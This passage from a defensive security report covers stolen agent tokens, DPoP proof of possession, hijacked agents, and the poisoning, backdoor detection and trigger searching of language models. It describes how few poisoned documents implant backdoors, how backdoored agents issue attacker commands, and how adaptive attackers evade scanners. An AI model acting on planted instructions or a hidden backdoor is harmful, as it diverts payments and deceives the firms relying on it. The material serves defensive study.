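time available = time until somebody detects the theft + time until the service rejects the token

Continuous access evaluation shortens only the delay between the decision to revoke a token and the moment it stops working. If access tokens last an hour, it might cut that delay from up to an hour to a few minutes. But in the Drift case, twelve days passed between the first known use of the tokens and their revocation, and a faster process would not have helped until somebody decided to revoke them.

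Companies can also cancel tokens and other credentials that they no longer need. According to the security firm Huntress, whose report Datadog cites, the Klue attacker got in with a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never removed. Microsoft's tool for Salesforce can list connected apps that nobody has used for 90 days or more. Removing an unused app stops future thieves from using its tokens, even if nobody detects the theft.

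### Tokens that need a secret key

A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular secret key. One standard for this is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which the internet's standards body published as RFC 9449. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone.
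2. When the provider issues an access token, it puts a fingerprint of the public key inside. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the key.
3. For each call, the program writes a proof and signs it with the private key. The proof contains the public key, the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service uses the public key to check the signature. It then checks that:

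fingerprint of the public key in the proof = fingerprint inside the token

A thief who has the token but not the private key can only sign a proof with a different key, whose fingerprint won't match the one tied to the token. Copying one of the agent's old proofs shouldn't work either, because each proof is tied to one request and the service can reject a proof whose identifier it has already received.

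Hagverdiyev ran eight checks on an implementation of DPoP, and it passed all of them:

| Check | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Valid token with a valid proof | Accept |
| Action outside the token's permissions | Reject |
| Stolen token without the private key | Reject |
| Proof signed with a different key | Reject |
| Reused proof | Reject |
| Proof for another type of request | Reject |
| Proof for another web address | Reject |
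| Proof for another token | Reject |

Of the eight checks, the first covers normal use, the second covers permissions, and the other six test whether the service rejects a missing or unsuitable proof. A correct implementation should give the same result every time, unlike a detector that scores how suspicious a request looks. The checks are therefore good evidence that the basic mechanism works. But they cover only Hagverdiyev's test system, and a commercial service could still implement DPoP badly or continue to accept ordinary bearer tokens.

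The protection also depends on where the program keeps the private key. If the key is in the same file as the token, a thief can copy both. The Drift attacker had access to the cloud environment that held the tokens, so DPoP would have helped only if the keys were stored where the attacker couldn't get them. A company can keep keys in a hardware device or a separate service that signs proofs without releasing them.

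Even that may not stop an attacker who runs code inside the agent's own system, as the Klue attacker did, because the code could ask the signing service for proofs just as the genuine program does. The attacker could no longer request proofs once the company removed the code, whereas a copied bearer token would keep working elsewhere until it expired or somebody cancelled it.

DPoP also can't help when a user gives an attacker permission directly. Microsoft reports that in campaigns that began in mid-2025, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a malicious app disguised as a Salesforce tool. Such an app would receive its own token and could supply its own key, so its proofs would be valid.

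### Why a hijacked agent gets through

The measures stop different kinds of misuse:

| Measure | Thief copies only an access token | Thief also copies the refresh token | Attacker runs code on the agent's server | Planted text hijacks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access tokens | Limits use to the time remaining | Little effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Revocation with continuous access evaluation | Stops use after detection | Stops use after detection | Stops use until the attacker gets new tokens | Stops use after detection |
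| Approved network addresses | Blocks use from elsewhere | Blocks use from elsewhere | No effect on requests from that server | No effect |
| DPoP with a protected key | Blocks use | Blocks use if both tokens require the key | No effect while the attacker can request proofs | No effect |

None of these measures prevents a hijacked agent from misusing its own valid token. Suppose a planted email makes the building firm's assistant send money to a new account. The program attaches a current token, signs the proof with the right key, and sends the request from its usual server. The request passes all of the bank's identity checks because it did come from the assistant. Revoking the token can stop later payments, but only after somebody notices the first one.

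Hagverdiyev's main experiment supports this. Permissions limited to the task blocked every harmful request with or without DPoP, so the experiment gives no evidence that DPoP added protection against a hijacked agent.

DPoP can still help if the planted text tells the assistant to steal a token instead of making a payment. If the assistant can read the configuration file where its bank token is stored, it might email the token to the attacker. The attacker could then use a bearer token from another computer, but not a DPoP token, unless the private key was in the same file.

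## Can a poisoned model be detected in a deployed agent?

A poisoned model passes every identity check because it runs inside the genuine agent and uses the agent's own token and key. Scanners have caught most of the backdoors that researchers planted to test them, but attackers have evaded some of these scanners by adapting to them. Once the agent is running, monitoring has little to detect until the backdoor's trigger appears. The harm then depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do.

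### What counts as model poisoning

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses "model poisoning" to mean hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It treats malicious code in a model's files separately, as malware. Such code can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for this code, but they won't find a backdoor in the weights because weights contain no code.

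An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and corrupt what it reads, including its saved notes, company documents and the descriptions of its tools. Microsoft's term doesn't cover these attacks, but IBM's broader term, "data poisoning", covers some of them.

The difference matters most when a firm has to repair the damage. The building firm can delete a false note it finds in its assistant's memory, but it would probably have to replace a poisoned model. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started work in 2020, tried to remove backdoors from models as well as detect them. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the methods can reduce the threat but can't guarantee a clean model.

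### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about as many poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a large model as in a small one (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

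The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also made a model switch from English to German, and poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model complied with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. None of these models used tools.

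In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived this conversion. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks (an average of 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so a capability test would not have exposed them.

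These results required many more poisoned documents. With 2,500, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. The 250-document result is therefore weak evidence that so few documents could make an agent divert a payment. But the attack grew stronger as the models got larger, and Hu and colleagues' largest model is small by commercial standards.

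### Why a behavioural baseline reveals little

A baseline recorded from a poisoned model may already treat harmful behaviour as normal, and most backdoors do nothing unusual until the trigger appears, which could take a long time. Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one session in 100,000. The chance that *n* sessions include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

For 10,000 sessions, the chance of including the trigger is about 9.5%. The firm would need about 69,000 sessions for a 50% chance and 300,000 for a 95% chance. Its records of 200 payment sessions would have a 0.2% chance. The formula also holds only if the trigger turns up at random, but an attacker who controls it might not use it until long after the firm has built its baseline.

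When the backdoor does fire, its actions appear in the trace. A payment to an unknown account is equally unusual whether a planted email or a backdoor caused it, so a behaviour detector might flag it, though perhaps after the money has gone. A filter for planted instructions is less likely to help, because the trigger may be an ordinary word or file name rather than an instruction.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for monitoring a model in use. Its method compares the meaning of the model's answers with a safe baseline and asks the model questions with known answers. It reached 92.5% accuracy with no false positives on a known backdoored model. However, a firm that suspects its model may not have a safe baseline, and the test measured changes in written answers, not tool calls.

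### Searching for the trigger

Before deploying a model, a defender can use trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find a trigger, an input that activates its backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitive tests, but it takes a lot of computing power. They consider the problem unsolved for large language models because there are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

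Microsoft's scanner narrows the search by using the model's own memory of its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat fragments of its training data. Backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples, which include the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that recur in these fragments.
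3. It adds each string to ordinary prompts and scores its effects. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable, and change what it writes.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten highest-scoring strings. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner labels the model backdoored.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that made them produce a fixed sentence, and five of six with backdoors that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 25%. It can detect a backdoor without finding the whole trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

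The defender needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean copy for comparison. But the last step depends on the kind of behaviour the defender is looking for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed sentences and another that counted security flaws in code. A firm worried about diverted payments might need a third. Microsoft warns that the scanner can't examine models available only through an online service, and recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

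The method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests, but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their simplest method added each of about 24,000 tokens to test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put it on the list, which a real defender couldn't do. Methods that searched for a trigger without such a list never found it.

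A string that makes a model misbehave may not be a planted trigger. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, 97% of random tokens made a safety classifier give the wrong answer, so it meant little that the real trigger ranked first. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can also develop "natural trojans", accidental weaknesses that an attacker can exploit like a backdoor. A firm might reasonably reject a model with such a weakness, but it couldn't conclude that somebody had tampered with it.

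### Inspecting the weights

Other methods look for signs of tampering in the weights without having to find the trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) made 114 backdoored versions of three open models by editing their weights directly, and collected 103 untampered models for comparison. They trained a detector to look for neurons with unusual weights. They also gave each model to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to inspect it and no clean copy to compare it with.

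*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner that checks the weights and searches for triggers. The table gives the results of both studies. "Cleared" means that the inspector judged a clean model to be clean.

| Inspector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Clean models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) | 28 of 31 |
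| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) | 0 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) | 96 of 103 |
| Tanveer's scanner | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

GPT-6 Astra rarely flagged a clean model as backdoored, but it gave no verdict on the other 102. Opus cleared most of the clean models, but it also cleared 47 of the 114 backdoored ones. Tanveer's scanner labelled every clean model "suspicious", along with the one backdoored model it missed. None of the three would give the building firm a dependable reason to trust a model.

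The detector's 91.4% is the highest rate in the table, but its developers trained it on other versions of the same three models, with the same kind of edit. It might do much worse on a backdoor that came from poisoned training data. Because the test included only 31 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be from 2% to 26%. Even at the measured 9.7%, if one model in 1,000 on a public download site were poisoned, the detector would raise more than 100 false alarms for each poisoned model it caught.

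A clean copy of the original model makes the search easier. Companies often fine-tune a public model, so an auditor can compare the fine-tuned version with the original. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several ways of turning the differences into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor made a model talk about whales, for example, "whale" should be near the top. The best method ranked a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

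The researchers knew which words to look for, so this result isn't a detection rate. An auditor would have to read the lists and decide what looked suspicious. All the models came from one base model with 4 billion parameters. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained harmless models on prompts that contained the trigger. One of their methods, which looks for triggers, ranked the trigger just as highly in these models. The method had found a word that the models had learned to recognise, so a high ranking doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor.

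Attackers who know about these methods can avoid some of them. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two forms of evasion, and no single method resisted both. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that reads the weights without running the model. The scan identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, but in none of the 16 backdoors from an attacker who adapted to the scan.

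### Reading a model's activations

Probes, which read a model's internal activations, can look for backdoors as well as injections. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained simple probes on models they had deliberately backdoored. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even when their training examples didn't include the trigger. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the probes require some idea of the behaviour to look for.

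*LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features to separate prompts with a trigger from similar prompts without one. The F1 score was nearly perfect in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The harmless backdoor switched the language of the output, and the researchers knew its triggers.

Haselhorst and colleagues' method doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the backdoor's behaviour, but it needs a public model that the defender believes is clean. They fine-tune this model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. This teaches it to imitate how the suspect normally behaves, but not a backdoor that those prompts never activate. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for prompts where the activations still differ.

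The method produces a ranked list of prompts for a person to read, so it has no detection rate or false-positive rate. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.9 for two backdoored models, compared with 0.31 for a random order. For a copy of a well-known backdoored model from earlier research, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers included some prompts close to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection to contain. If a firm's collection had none, the method might find nothing.

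*Watch the Weights*, a method that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, could work while an agent is running. It finds the main changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, then flags inputs that activate those changes unusually strongly. In its developers' tests, it stopped up to 100% of requests containing a trigger, with a false-positive rate below 1%. It needs the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base, so a firm that rents a model through an online service would need the provider to run it.

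### Checking where a model came from

A firm can check that it has received the model its supplier meant to send. The supplier publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from the model's files, and the firm recalculates the code after downloading them. If the codes differ, the files have changed. A digital signature also confirms who published the model. Neither check should fail if the files are intact.

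But as Tanveer points out, confirming a model's source doesn't show how it will behave. An employee could have altered the weights before the supplier signed them, or the supplier could have collected poisoned web pages without realising it. Hu and colleagues consider training data hard to screen because a small amount of poison is enough to corrupt a model. A screening tool would have to catch almost all of it.

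Zeng and colleagues advise buyers to ask which base model the supplier started from, what it changed, and what audits it carried out. Knowing the base model also makes comparisons like Petrowitsch and colleagues' possible. Zeng and colleagues warn that a model's popularity is no evidence of its safety, because a backdoored model can work well for nearly everyone who uses it.

### Poisoned memory and tool descriptions

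Text is easier to inspect than weights. A firm can keep an approved copy of every tool description and stop the agent if one changes. This catches every later alteration, but legitimate updates will also need approval, and it doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious. Such checks matter because, in tests of RATION, every attack that got past its limits had changed a trusted part of the agent's set-up.

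Memory is harder to protect because the agent is supposed to change it. Suppose an email on Monday gives the building firm's assistant a new bank account number for the roofer, and the assistant saves it. By Friday, the number looks like one the firm already had. A filter may miss the note because it contains no command. If the software recorded the source of each note, it could refuse to use an account number that came from an email.

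AgentDojo doesn't measure how well filters catch such notes, because the agent reads the planted text during the same task instead of saving it for days. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) treats memory as a separate route for poisoning. It reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and finds 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defences. It also rates the papers on four aspects of quality, and relevance to real-world use scored lowest, averaging 2.9 out of 5.

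### What permissions can do once a backdoor fires

A backdoor can make a model write a harmful tool call, but the call takes effect only if the program running the agent executes it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the agent's permissions, not on how much of the model the attacker changed. For example, a list of approved accounts would stop a backdoored assistant from paying any other account. Hu and colleagues recommend minimal permissions, lists of allowed actions, and human confirmation for risky actions.

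They didn't test any of these defences on their poisoned agents. Zeng and colleagues measured detection by inspecting stored models, not by monitoring agents at work. The tests of Progent, RATION and Hagverdiyev's permissions used planted text, not poisoned models. So none of these studies measured how often permissions or monitoring would stop a poisoned agent.

Alhindi's script is probably the closest substitute for a poisoned model. It made every call that an attack required, much as a reliable backdoor might, and succeeded in 27% of cases even though its permissions were limited to the task. Tighter limits on payees and amounts could lower that figure.

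If the model that writes Progent's or RATION's permission limits were poisoned, a trigger in the user's request might make it write limits that allowed the attack. A poisoned model that approves or blocks actions might likewise approve the attack if its input contained the trigger. A firm could reduce these risks by using a model from a different supplier for the checks, or by having a person write the most important limits.

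Some backdoors can do harm through actions the agent is allowed to take. A system that checks only which files an agent may edit wouldn't flag the insecure code in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests. Permissions also wouldn't stop a backdoored assistant from giving the building firm's owner a false summary of a contract.
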